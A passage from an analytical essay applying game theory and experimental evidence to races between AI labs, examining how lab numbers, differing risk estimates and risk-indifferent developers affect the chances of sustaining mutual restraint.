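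The models also assume that a second builder adds no danger. In the LessWrong model, this is because the first superintelligence defeats or prevents any later one. According to a comment under the post, if the loser's AI could also cause a catastrophe, holding back can be best whatever the rival does. If the two risks are independent and |D| is 9W, holding back becomes best once q exceeds about 11 percent. Under those assumptions, mutual racing would stop being an equilibrium almost as soon as the prisoner's dilemma ended.

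Grace reached a similar conclusion in a model where a player divides its effort between safety and speed. In one example, the opponent puts everything into speed, unaligned AGI has only a 7 percent chance of causing doom, and the player's safety work is half as useful to the opponent as to the player. The player still does best to put everything into safety, because making the likely winner safer is worth more than any chance of finishing first. Grace warns that such models are sensitive to the numbers put into them and probably not very good.

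A lab that believes it is safer than its rivals has more reason to race. Tan calls this incentive a saviour premium, equal to |D| times the difference between the two labs' chances of success. If |D| is 9W and a lab thinks its own AI is 10 percentage points more likely to be aligned, the premium is 0.9W, almost as much as the prize itself. The premium disappears if the rival will not build, so assurance of the rival's restraint could still remove it. But a lab that puts its own q at 20 percent and its rival's at 30 would need to be 55 percent sure of that restraint, up from 44. The premium also grows with fear of catastrophe, so some of the labs whose restraint the stag-hunt view depends on may be the most eager to build first.

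### What winning is worth

The LessWrong post treats a ratio of 9 to 1 between catastrophe and victory as conservative, because catastrophe would mean a complete loss of human control over the future and probably extinction. It adds that Amodei and Elon Musk, the head of xAI, have put the chance of this at 10 percent or more, while Altman has called it "not zero". The formula also depends on how much each man values winning, which cannot be determined from these remarks. A lab head may also think the danger comes mainly from other people's systems, and so assign a much lower q to building alone.

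The prize could be very large, because the winner might shape the whole future according to its own values, as one commenter under the post observed. Grace had already listed a more personal motive in 2022: if advanced AI makes very long lives possible, a delay could mean dying just before they arrive. Suppose a lab head would lose 40 years of life in a catastrophe and gain 400 if all went well. The threshold is then 400/440, so the lab head would build at any risk of catastrophe below about 91 percent. If a rival's success would bring the same 400 years, the lab head would also rather the rival build than have nobody build.

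That calculation compares building now with never building, but pacing only delays building. Suppose the delay makes AI safe and carries a 1 percent chance that the lab head dies before it arrives. Waiting is then worth 0.99 × 400, or 396 years, while building at once is worth 400 − 440q, which is better only if q is below about 0.9 percent. The wish for a longer life is therefore a strong argument against a permanent ban but a weak one against a short delay, provided that the delay does remove the danger. The reply doesn't work for someone who wants the power, money or fame of being first, because a rival's success brings none of those.

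### One race, two games

Labs can disagree about q, W and D, so the same race can be a stag hunt for one lab and a prisoner's dilemma for another. Suppose that for both labs W is 1 and D is −9, but Lab A puts q at 20 percent and Lab B puts it at 5 percent. Each lab's payoffs by its own estimate are:

| | Lab B holds back | Lab B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A holds back** | 0, 0 | −2.60, 0.50 |
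| **Lab A builds** | −1.00, −1.40 | −1.80, −0.45 |

Both labs prefer joint restraint to a joint race. Lab A would hold back if it could count on Lab B to do the same, but Lab B does better by building no matter what Lab A does. Lab A can work this out, so it builds too, and the only equilibrium is for both to race. Abraham and colleagues assume that both sides assess the risks the same way, and they list differing perceptions as one of their model's limits.

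Evidence about q could change the game in either direction. A finding that convinced Lab B that the risk was above 10 percent would make restraint possible without any penalty, while one that convinced Lab A that the risk was 5 percent would leave both labs in a prisoner's dilemma. Inspections can show Lab A whether Lab B is building, but not whether Lab B would want to build if Lab A held back. With each additional lab at the frontier, the others have to guess one more lab's estimate of the risk.

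## The view that every additional lab makes restraint harder

The games so far have had two players. A common view is that each new lab makes a slowdown harder to sustain, because a defector can take business from more rivals and has a smaller share of its own to lose. To isolate the effect of the number of labs, suppose that they all have the same abilities, fear the same disaster and want the same prize.

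### Dividing a market

Suppose n labs share a market that is worth 1 in each round. While all of them pace, each gets 1/n. A lab that races takes the whole market for one round, after which every lab races and competition reduces their profits to 0. With a discount factor of δ, pacing is worth (1/n)/(1 − δ) and racing is worth 1, so a lab will pace if

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

The minimum is 0.5 for two labs, 0.67 for three, 0.8 for five and 0.9 for ten. It rises because a defector always stands to gain the whole market, while labs that pace themselves divide it into smaller shares as their number grows. If rivals take four rounds to notice a defector, the minimum increases to 0.84 for two labs and 0.95 for five.

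### Sharing a benefit

Pacing might also produce a benefit that labs do not have to divide. Suppose there are n labs, and each one that paces loses 1, perhaps in sales, and makes the world safer by an amount worth m to every lab, including itself. If m is less than 1, a lab gains less from its own pacing than it loses, so it does better by racing in any single round. If m is more than 1/n, all the labs still prefer pacing together to racing together.

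When everyone paces, each lab gets nm − 1 per round. A lab that defects gets (n − 1)m once, from the restraint of the others, and then 0 when they all race. It will pace if

δ ≥ (1 − m)/((n − 1)m).

If m stays the same, this minimum falls as n rises. A defector loses the benefit of every other lab's restraint, so it loses more when there are more labs.

The result changes if a new lab reduces the other labs' shares of the benefit. Suppose the total benefit of one lab's restraint is always 1.2, split equally among the labs, so m is 1.2/n. The table compares the minimum discount factor in the three cases.

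| Labs | Market divided among labs | Benefit of 0.6 to every lab | Benefit of 1.2 split among labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.81 |

AI development has features of all three. Labs divide customers and revenue, but if one lab's slowdown lowers the chance of human extinction by one percentage point, every lab gets the full benefit, whether there are two of them or ten. A new lab can still shrink that benefit by reducing the effect of each lab's slowdown on the total danger. If ten labs are working towards the same dangerous capability, a pause by one of them may hardly delay its arrival.

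In Fudenberg and Koh's model, only the most capable firm's position affects the hazard. If the same were true with ten labs, nine could slow down without making anyone safer, as long as the tenth raced ahead. Each lab would then need to be confident that all the others would slow down too.

### Trusting several rivals at once

Suppose each of a lab's rivals has a 90 percent chance of restraining its pace, independently of the others. The chance that all of them do so is 90 percent with two labs in total, 81 percent with three, 66 percent with five and 39 percent with ten.

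This matters even in a stag hunt, where no lab wants to race alone. In the earlier example with a 20 percent chance of losing control, a lab needed to be 44 percent sure that its one rival would hold back. To be equally sure that all its rivals will hold back, it has to be 67 percent sure of each with three labs, 82 percent with five and 91 percent with ten.

Real labs are unlikely to decide independently. They read the same research and see the same accidents, and a frightening incident could persuade all of them to slow down, or none of them. If their choices always matched, the chance that all of them show restraint would be 90 percent, however many labs there were. But the calculation also keeps each rival's probability of restraint at 90 percent, and a rival with nine competitors of its own may be less willing to slow down.

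More labs also create more opportunities for mistakes. Suppose each lab has a 2 percent chance per round of being wrongly accused of racing. If a single accusation starts permanent racing, the chance that restraint survives ten rounds is 67 percent with two labs, 36 percent with five and 13 percent with ten. The labs could agree to overlook a first accusation, but a lab that really had raced would then collect the temptation payoff for longer.

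### More teams and less safety

Labs can also compete by neglecting safety instead of speeding up their research. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice for n teams trying to build the first powerful AI. The paper began as a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute and appeared in a journal in 2016.

Each team has a capability c, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if another team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster.

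Armstrong and colleagues use e to measure enmity between teams. At e = 0, a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. They use μ to measure how much skill matters. When μ is small, a less capable team can easily make up for its lower skill by taking more risk.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more than letting a rival win, so the gain is εse/μ. The cost is the extra chance of a disaster if the team would have won anyway. A team wins one time in n, so this cost is ε/n. The gain and the cost are equal when

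s = μ/(en).

The gain from taking a risk does not depend on the number of teams, n, but the expected loss falls as n rises, because each team is less likely to be the one whose carelessness matters. The probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. With μ and e both equal to 1, the probability is 50 percent for two teams, 67 percent for three and 80 percent for five.

If every team knows how capable the others are, the most capable team always wins. It needs to take more risk when the second team is close behind. Each additional team makes a close second more likely, which raises the risk.

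More teams can reduce the risk if each team knows only its own capability. A team with capability x then chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. More competition lowers the safety level of any given team. It also makes the winner likely to be more capable, and more capable teams take less risk. The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these probabilities of disaster when e is 0.5:

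| What each team knows | 2 teams, μ = 1 | 5 teams, μ = 1 | 2 teams, μ = 4 | 5 teams, μ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 56% | 72% | 4.7% | 4.0% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% | 12% | 27% |

At this level of enmity, five teams that know only their own capabilities are safer than two once μ exceeds about 3.8. At that point the risk with two teams is only about 5 percent, so the exception applies to races that are already fairly safe. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge. They think splitting teams up would help only in very specific situations, and only if the new teams somehow forgot each other's capabilities.

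Less hostility between teams can offset an increase in their number. When teams know nothing about capabilities, the risk depends only on enmity multiplied by the number of teams, so halving enmity cancels the effect of doubling the number of teams. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) extends the model to include a promise by every developer to donate part of any enormous profits. Losing is less painful if the winner gives much of the prize to causes that the losers also value.

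Suppose there are five teams, μ and enmity (e) are both 1, and the winner must donate half of its prize to causes whose success every team considers 40 percent as bad as a disaster. Bova and colleagues' formula then gives an effective enmity of 0.625 instead of 1. The five teams behave about as three would without the donation, and the risk of disaster falls from 80 to 68 percent.

Teams in this model choose only once, so none can punish a rival later. The model shows how additional competitors strengthen the temptation to take risks, but it leaves out the difficulty of monitoring and responding to them. It also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, so an extra team adds danger only through its effect on the winner.

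### The same resources in more hands

A new lab usually brings more money, staff and computing power into the industry, which could speed up AI even if the labs' incentives stayed the same. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) separates the effect of having more labs from the effect of having more resources by holding the industry's total resources fixed. Each firm divides its share between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of doom but delays AGI.

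When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they move more of it from safety to speed, which raises the chance that AGI, once built, leads to doom. For example, if two firms would put 60 percent of the pool into speed and five firms would put in 80 percent, going from two firms to five would halve the resources left for safety. These percentages are illustrative and do not come from the paper.

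Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI only while the number of firms stays below a critical level. Beyond that level the expected value is negative, yet the firms still race. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well join and hope to win.

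For example, suppose the winner gains 10 if its AGI is safe and every firm loses 10 if it is not. At a 40 percent risk that the AGI is unsafe, reaching it first is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10, or 2. If additional competitors push the risk up to 60 percent, reaching it first is worth −2. But letting an equally risky rival finish first is worth −6, so a firm still prefers to race. This resembles Tan's suicide region, except that the risk here rises with the number of firms, while in Tan's model it is fixed.

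In the example, all the firms would prefer that nobody built AGI once the risk reached 60 percent. A firm would also refuse to build alone at that risk, which is the condition for a stag hunt. But if its rivals stopped, the firm would have less reason to hurry and could spend more on safety. If that brought its risk below 50 percent, it would again gain by building alone and be tempted to defect.

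### How much a third or fourth lab might matter

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, quantifies the effect of additional labs in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The model covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab puts 5 percent of its compute into safety and chooses how to divide the rest between capability research and serving customers.

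A catastrophe at any lab destroys every lab's future business. Otherwise, each lab keeps a business worth B, and one of them also wins a prize worth Π. Finishing early improves a lab's chance of winning the prize but doesn't guarantee it. In the baseline, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5, so a lab that finishes a year ahead of two equal rivals wins 55 percent of the time.

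Slowing down gives safety research more time, but it also prolongs the industry's exposure to AI that is already dangerous. Gan calls the net benefit the value of a month, V, which is how much each extra month reduces cumulative hazard (the total over the takeoff period). In the baseline, V is higher when labs put more compute into research.

The incentive to race depends on how a single lab weighs one month of delay:

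- With N labs, each accounts for 1/N of the industry's hazard, so a lab that delays alone lowers cumulative hazard by only V/N.
- Delay costs it r, the monthly discount rate, because its payoff arrives later.
- Delay also costs it κ(N − 1)π/N in lost chances of winning. Here κ measures how strongly the prize depends on finishing early, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs have at stake, or Π/(Π + NB).

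Multiplying both sides by N shows that a lab will accept the delay only if

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Gan calls the right-hand side the racing hurdle. Both of its terms rise with N, the first because each lab takes into account a smaller share of the danger it creates, and the second because each lab has more rivals to win the prize from.

The baseline sets r to 0.25 percent a month, κ to 7.5 percent a month and the prize to three times the value of each lab's business. With two labs, π is 3/5 and the hurdle is 0.5 + 7.5 × 1 × 0.6, or 5.0 percent a month. The results for two to five labs are:

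| Labs | Racing hurdle per month | Compute spent on research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| 5 | 12.5% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

The third lab adds the most to the probability of catastrophe, 22 percentage points. The fourth adds 6, and the fifth adds nothing because the labs already put all their compute into research except the 5 percent set aside for safety. In this model, the number of labs matters most when there are few of them, and one lab leaving an industry of five would do little to reduce the risk.

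These figures describe an illustrative scenario. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent for three labs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose κ so that three labs would put half their compute into research. The row for three labs is therefore an input to the model, and only the other rows are results.

The size of the effect also depends on the scenario. If the takeoff period at baseline research spending lasted 12 months instead of 18 and κ stayed the same, three labs would already be at the 95 percent limit, so a fourth could not push research any higher.

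Adding a lab that is far behind should also weaken restraint less than adding one at the frontier. With the baseline κ, a lab that finishes one year behind two equal rivals has a 17 percent chance of winning the prize, but one that finishes three years behind has a 3 percent chance. An industry with two leaders and several labs far behind may therefore behave more like one with two labs than like one with many close competitors.

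### When each lab brings its own danger

In the main case, Gan assumes that adding a lab does not change the industry's total hazard if research shares stay the same. Each lab's part of the hazard falls from a half to a third to a quarter as labs join, so the benefit of its restraint shrinks. This assumption isolates the change in incentives, but it may understate the danger of adding labs. If every lab trains its own powerful models and any of them could escape control, a fourth lab adds another possible source of catastrophe.

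Gan therefore considers a second case in which each lab's hazard at a given research share stays at its three-lab value. The hurdle becomes 3r + 3κ(1 − 1/N)π. With the same numbers, it is 7.5 percent a month for two labs, 8.3 percent for three, 8.0 percent for four and 7.5 percent for five. Beyond three labs, each newcomer makes the others slightly more willing to slow down, because each lab weighs a smaller chance of winning the prize against the business it could lose.

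Adding labs can still increase the danger. Five labs face the same hurdle as two, so they put the same share of compute into research, but together they create 2.5 times the cumulative hazard. In Gan's calibrated cases, total risk rises with each additional lab from one to five, though Gan notes that this need not hold for all parameter values.

More labs can therefore make the world more dangerous without making any of them harder to restrain. There is a reason to want fewer frontier labs in either case, but predicting whether labs will hold back requires knowing whether a newcomer adds danger or mainly reduces each lab's share of it.

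### Experiments with firms and groups

Economists have studied group size with experimental markets in which each participant acts as a firm and decides how much to produce. The price falls as total output rises, so the firms earn the most as a group when they all limit output, but each can gain by producing more while the others hold back. Limiting output resembles pacing, and the firms divide the reward for it.

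Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2001), in *Two are Few and Four are Many*, reviewed earlier experiments of this kind and ran new ones with two, three, four and five firms. They found that two firms sometimes colluded, while three tended to produce about the equilibrium output of a one-shot game. Four or five firms never colluded and usually produced at least that much, and in some of these markets output came close to the level of perfect competition.

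This change is sharper than the trigger formula implies. In a simple version of such a market, where price falls linearly with output and unit costs are constant, the minimum discount factor for full collusion is (n + 1)²/(n² + 6n + 1), which rises only from 0.53 for two firms to 0.64 for five. Larger groups may therefore fail mainly because they struggle to agree on restraint and trust one another to keep to it, rather than because each member has much more to gain by defecting.

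Extra time does not seem to produce lasting collusion among four firms. Earlier researchers had found that markets that were very competitive in their first 25 to 50 periods slowly became collusive over 1,200. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth repeated the long experiment and found the same for two firms. But none of their four-firm markets became permanently collusive, and average output stayed above the equilibrium level.

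Later experiments mostly agree, although some of the differences are small. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* reviews this literature and reports more collusion as the number of firms falls from six to four and from four to two. Another experiment it covers found more collusion with two firms than with three, but the difference was not statistically significant among managers. Several of these results come from conditions where participants could not communicate or could not punish one another. Frontier labs can talk to each other and make public commitments, so they may have better ways to coordinate than the firms in these experiments.

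Large groups can cooperate when their members do not have to divide the benefit. Isaac, Walker and Williams tested this in the 1990s with a game like the one in which each player pays 1 and everyone receives m. When m was 0.3, groups of 40 and 100 people contributed more on average than groups of 4 and 10. This fits the claim that larger groups can do better if m is fixed, since the formula above gives a minimum discount factor of 0.78 for four players and 0.06 for forty at that value of m. However, the players risked only small sums of money, and a few people who gave nothing could not cancel what the others contributed. A single lab that races could cancel the other labs' restraint if the danger depends on whichever lab is furthest ahead.

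### Language models in races of three to five

A more direct test would vary the number of players in an AI race. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, did this with language models in place of people. They adapted the race between safe and unsafe development that Fernández Domingos and Han had run with pairs of human participants, and had copies of the same model compete in groups of three, four and five. The share of choices that were unsafe was:

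| Players | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.2% | 83.7% |
| 4 | 26.8% | 87.0% |
| 5 | 21.9% | 84.0% |

Neither model made unsafe choices steadily more often as the group grew. Group size made much less difference than the choice of model or the instructions. In separate tests, Pham and colleagues described each company's executive as more or less willing to take risks. Switching from the most to the least cautious description raised the share of unsafe choices by about 50 percentage points for GPT-5-nano and 98 for GPT-5.4-nano.

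Pham and colleagues do not attribute the differences between groups to group size. They ran only ten races for each combination of model, risk level and group size, and no matching two-player races. Changing the number of players also changed the payoffs. By their formula, when everyone always develops safely, each player earns 0.33 per round in a group of three, earns nothing in a group of four, and loses 0.20 in a group of five. When everyone develops unsafely, each player earns exactly 1 more per round at each group size.

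As in the human experiment, a player's unsafe choices put only that player's own winnings at risk, so players have little reason to value each other's caution. That shared interest in caution is what would sustain restraint among a group of labs.

It is also unclear how well such models understand the game. Pham and colleagues tested a different small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22 percent of the time.

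When Pham and colleagues reanalysed the human data, the opponent's previous move carried 48 percent of the weight in predicting whether a player would choose unsafe development next. In the evolutionary model that Fernández Domingos and Han built to interpret their results, players who copy the opponent's last move do best at the two higher levels of risk, at least when success strongly determines which strategies spread. Copying is straightforward with one opponent, but a player with four has to decide whether to respond when one of them takes a risk or wait until most of them do. The human experiment used only pairs, so it cannot show which rule people would follow or whether restraint would survive under either.

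## The view that developers indifferent to risk end the restraint of the others

In the examples so far, every lab has feared the same disaster, so each has had something to lose if the others raced. A developer that gives no weight to catastrophe has no such reason to hold back. A common view is that one such developer ends everyone else's restraint, because cautious labs would fall behind it without making anyone safer. This is true under some assumptions about how the danger arises, but under others cautious labs can keep holding back despite a few indifferent rivals, and the maximum number can be calculated.

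### Disbelief, unconcern and fatalism

The safety benefit a lab sees in its own pacing is the product of three things: how likely it thinks a catastrophe is, how much it would mind one, and how much its pacing would reduce the likelihood. If any of these is zero, the lab acts as if there were no danger.

Some developers may not believe in the risk. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2020 survey that counted 72 AGI research projects in 37 countries, several of them led by people who dismissed safety concerns.

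Other developers may believe in the risk without caring about it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster costs a firm only its future profits. A firm that expects to go bankrupt unless it wins the race has little future profit to lose, whatever it thinks the risk is.

A lab may also care a great deal about the risk but be fatalistic, thinking that its own caution changes nothing. According to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, when people ask why developers don't stop, the usual answer is that if one lab doesn't build the technology, another lab or country will.

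New evidence might change the mind of a lab that does not believe in the risk. An unconcerned lab responds only to losses it cares about, such as a fine, so the evidence would not affect it. A fatalistic lab still wants its rivals to slow down, which gives those rivals some influence over it.

A lab that takes the risk seriously can also behave like an indifferent one if it underestimates the hazard. In the earlier two-firm illustration, a firm that estimates the effective hazard at 0.3 prefers joint racing to joint pacing, even if the true figure is 0.9.

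### Why the threat of racing fails

With the same illustration, the model's formulas give the value of each outcome to a firm that ignores disaster altogether, per unit of its current profit:

| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Indifferent firm paces** | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| **Indifferent firm races** | 0.67 | 0.50 |

A firm indifferent to risk does better by racing whatever its rival does. It also prefers both firms racing to both pacing, a situation that *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* calls Deadlock. A cautious rival can threaten to race forever unless the indifferent firm slows down, but the threat has no effect because the indifferent firm gets only 0.40 if it slows down and 0.50 if the rival carries out the threat.

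The threat of joint racing could still restrain the indifferent firm if it also cost that firm money. In the earlier example of labs dividing a market, profits fall to zero once everyone races, so a developer that cared only about profit would have a reason to go slowly. This restraint would resemble a price-fixing cartel and last only as long as slow development was more profitable for the labs as a group. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, that is true only if the firms fear disaster.

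### Five labs with free riders

Suppose, as in the earlier game with a shared benefit, that a lab loses 1 by pacing and that its restraint benefits every lab equally, here by 0.4. If five cautious labs all pace, each gains 5 × 0.4 − 1 = 1.0 per round, and the earlier formula gives a minimum discount factor of 0.375.

An indifferent lab gives no value to safety, so by its own reckoning it loses 1 by pacing and nothing by racing, whatever the others do. Suppose the cautious labs recognise this, overlook its racing, and threaten only one another. The results for five labs are:

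| Indifferent labs | Labs that pace | Gain to each pacing lab | Minimum discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 1.0 | 0.375 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.6 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.2 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 2 | −0.2 | None |

With two indifferent labs, the other three can still restrain each other, but they gain much less and have to be twice as patient. If a third lab is also indifferent, the remaining two lose by pacing, so no amount of patience will make them do it.

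In this example, the cautious labs need the same discount factor to sustain restraint as they would without the indifferent labs. An indifferent lab adds danger of its own, but it does not reduce how much one cautious lab benefits from another's restraint. If a sixth lab that always raced joined five cautious ones, their minimum discount factor would stay at 0.375. If one of the five became indifferent instead, the minimum would rise to 0.50, making restraint harder to sustain.

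This holds only if the cautious labs agree on which developers' racing to ignore. Under a strict trigger strategy, a single indifferent developer would end the restraint of the other four and reduce each one's payoff by 0.6 per round.

If cautious labs keep pacing and overlook the few that don't, each cautious lab is tempted to pretend to be indifferent. With one lab that really is indifferent, the other four get 0.6 each. If one of the four convinces the rest that it will never slow down, it gets 1.2 and the other three get 0.2 each. With two labs that really are indifferent, pretending no longer helps. The two labs still pacing would lose by continuing, so they would race, and the pretender would get nothing.

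A fatalistic lab puts no value on its own restraint but still values that of each rival at 0.4. When the other four pace, it gets 1.6 by racing and 0.6 by pacing. If racing would make the others race too, it will pace if its discount factor is at least (1.6 − 0.6)/1.6 = 0.625. Its rivals can therefore hold it back, but only if it is more patient than an ordinary cautious lab needs to be. They can't hold it back if it also believes that they will race whatever it does.

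### The smallest coalition that gains

The economist Thomas Schelling analyzed the general version of this problem in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973), which studies either-or choices in which each person's payoff depends on how many others choose the same way. For a prisoner's dilemma with many players, he defined k as the size of the smallest group whose members gain by cooperating even if everyone else defects.

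In the five-lab example, k, the smallest number of labs that gain by pacing together, is 3. Each pacing lab gives up 1, and three pacing labs produce a benefit of 1.2 for every lab, while two produce only 0.8. If each pacing lab gives every lab a benefit of m, k is the smallest whole number above 1/m. When three labs pace, each free rider gets 1.2 and each member gets 0.2. The members may resent this, but they would be worse off if they all stopped pacing.

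How k changes as more outsiders arrive depends on what the group is trying to achieve. In Schelling's examples, shipowners who pay for a lighthouse can break even however many others use its light for free. But if enough whalers hunt without limit, those who limit their catch will not benefit from their restraint, however many of them there are.

He also imagines a harbour that clogs when more than 40 vessels use it at once. If 90 of 100 shipowners operate only a third of the time, 30 of their vessels and the 10 others are in use at once, which is the most the harbour can take. With 120 shipowners, all of them would have to limit their use in this way, so adding 20 shipowners raises the number who must do so by 30.

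Pacing is like the lighthouse if each lab's models are a separate source of danger, because one lab's restraint removes some danger whatever the others do. It is closer to whaling if racing labs undo part of what the cautious ones achieve, for example by winning their customers and spending the revenue on faster research. Suppose the benefit of one lab's restraint always totals 2, shared equally among all labs, however many there are. With five labs, each again gets 0.4. If two indifferent labs enter the field, the five cautious ones gain 0.43 each from restraining together instead of 1.0, and if five enter, they gain nothing. The coalition then has to include more than half of all labs for its members to gain.

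A coalition large enough to benefit its members can still have trouble growing. Once three of five labs have unconditionally committed to limiting their pace, the other two have no reason to join, because if both did, each would gain 0.8 and give up 1. As Schelling points out, the coalition could threaten to disband unless they join. If the threat brings in both outsiders, each lab gets a net benefit of 1.0, and if it fails and the coalition disbands, each gets nothing. The threat would sway a cautious free rider but not one indifferent to risk.

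*Beyond Dominance and Nash* uses the term "resilience against defections" for the number of defectors that an equilibrium can withstand. In the five-lab example, labs can withstand two defectors with a discount factor of 0.8, one with 0.6, and none with 0.4. The number of indifferent developers that would end restraint therefore depends on how patient the cautious ones are.

### When one reckless lab is enough

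The five-lab example assumes that every lab's restraint removes the same amount of danger. This is roughly true if hazards are additive, meaning that each lab adds its own separate risk to the total. Suppose each lab has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if it races and a 2 percent chance if it paces, independently of the others. The chance of catastrophe is 41 percent if all five race, 17 percent if one races and four pace, and 10 percent if all five pace, so the four cautious labs achieve most of the possible reduction without the fifth.

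The other four labs' restraint helps less if the indifferent lab is more dangerous, because it only makes a difference if the indifferent lab doesn't cause a catastrophe anyway. If the indifferent lab has a 10 percent chance of causing one, the other four reduce the total risk by 24 percentage points when they hold back instead of racing. They reduce it by 13 points if that chance is 50 percent, by less than 3 if it is 90 percent, and not at all if the indifferent lab is certain to cause a catastrophe.

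Restraint can also become worthless when the indifferent lab is only moderately dangerous. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, only the leader's capability affects the hazard, so the rival of an indifferent leader gives up profit by slowing down and makes no one safer. A cautious firm level with or behind an indifferent rival therefore races.

A cautious leader has a better option, because it can hold back until its rival catches up. Suppose it is on the safety line with a lead of 0.1 over a rival that always races. If it advances only as fast as safety does, the rival needs 0.2 units of time to catch up, and neither firm faces any hazard until then. With an effective hazard of 1.2, the formulas give a value of 0.322 for waiting and 0.313 for racing at once. The leader therefore waits, even though it knows its rival never will. Below an effective hazard of 1.0, it would rather race at once.

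In this model, waiting only postpones the danger, because both firms race once they are level. The delay is worth more if safety researchers can use it to make a lasting difference. The faster entrants catch up with labs that slow down, the shorter the delay can be.

A lab that cares about the danger might still act recklessly by mistake, and one such lab may be enough for disaster. Rendall and colleagues point out that even responsible developers are likely to disagree about what is safe, so the least cautious of them may determine the outcome. Researchers call this the unilateralist's curse. If each of five labs has a 20 percent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one does so is 67 percent.

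### "Better us than them"

Some people think that cautious labs should respond to a reckless rival by racing to finish first. Suppose an indifferent entrant would cause a catastrophe with probability 0.5 if it won the race. A cautious lab in a hurry would cause one with probability 0.3, and it would win 80 percent of the time. If the cautious lab races, the probability of catastrophe is

0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.34.

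If the lab doesn't race and the entrant wins, the probability of catastrophe is 0.5. Racing lowers that probability by about a third, so on these numbers a lab that cares only about safety should race.

The argument holds only if the lab remains safer than the entrant while hurrying. Racing replaces some of the entrant's victories with the lab's, which reduces the danger only if the lab's probability of failure is below the entrant's 0.5, however likely the lab is to win. At 0.6, racing would raise the overall probability of failure to 0.58. Haste increases the risk of failure, especially if a second cautious lab reasons the same way and the two race each other as well as the entrant. A lab is also a poor judge of its own safety, and several labs can each believe that they are the careful one.

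The comparison assumes that the entrant will build the technology regardless. If it might not, racing is better only if the chance that it builds is above 0.34/0.5, or 68 percent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing makes opponents more likely to race, so a lab that races to beat a rival may draw in an entrant that would otherwise have stayed out. Pressure could also make an entrant more careless, but this matters less here. If it raised the entrant's probability of failure from 0.5 to 0.7, the overall probability of failure with racing would be 0.38, still below the 0.5 from standing aside.

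The choice between racing and standing aside also leaves out the option of seeking an agreement. Suppose an agreement would reduce the probability of catastrophe to 0.1 if it held, but the entrant would win unopposed if the agreement failed. Seeking the agreement would then be better than racing if it had more than a 40 percent chance of holding. An entrant that is truly indifferent to risk will not accept an agreement voluntarily, so an agreement probably depends on a rule that binds every developer.

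A lab with a lead can slow down without giving up the race. If slowing down reduced its own probability of failure to 0.15 and it still won 70 percent of the time, the probability of catastrophe would be 0.7 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.5, or about 0.26, compared with 0.34 at full speed. Aschenbrenner made a similar case for the United States, which he thought should build a lead over China and use part of it for safety if necessary. Rendall and colleagues reply that he assumed the American government would treat safety as an important goal, and that the Trump administration has shown little concern for it.

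The same difficulty arises among labs, because a lead reduces danger only if the leader is willing to use it up by slowing down. Two cautious labs that are both ahead of an entrant indifferent to risk may be unable to slow down, since each fears that the other will pull away. The two leaders then have reason to restrain each other for as long as their lead lasts, rather than give up on restraint because of the entrant.

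### How restraint unravels

Cautious labs differ in how many racing rivals they will tolerate. A lab that barely tolerates the current number may abandon its restraint when another appears, which can then lead the next lab to do the same.

Schelling illustrates this with people who each have a 60-watt lamp and need 100 watts to read by. A neighbour's lamp gives half as much light as one's own. If they sit in a circle, each has 60 + 30 + 30, or 120 watts, and they all keep their lamps on. If they sit in a line, the people at the ends get only 90 watts and switch off. Their neighbours then drop to 90 watts and switch off too, until the whole line is dark. The lamps and needs are the same in both cases, but a line has two people who don't get enough light to make keeping their lamps on worthwhile.

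The same can happen in the five-lab example. Suppose the labs have discount factors of 0.45, 0.7, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9. If all five care about safety, they can sustain restraint, because each is above the minimum of 0.375. Now suppose one of the most patient labs becomes indifferent:

- With four labs left, the minimum rises to 0.50, and the lab at 0.45 starts to race.
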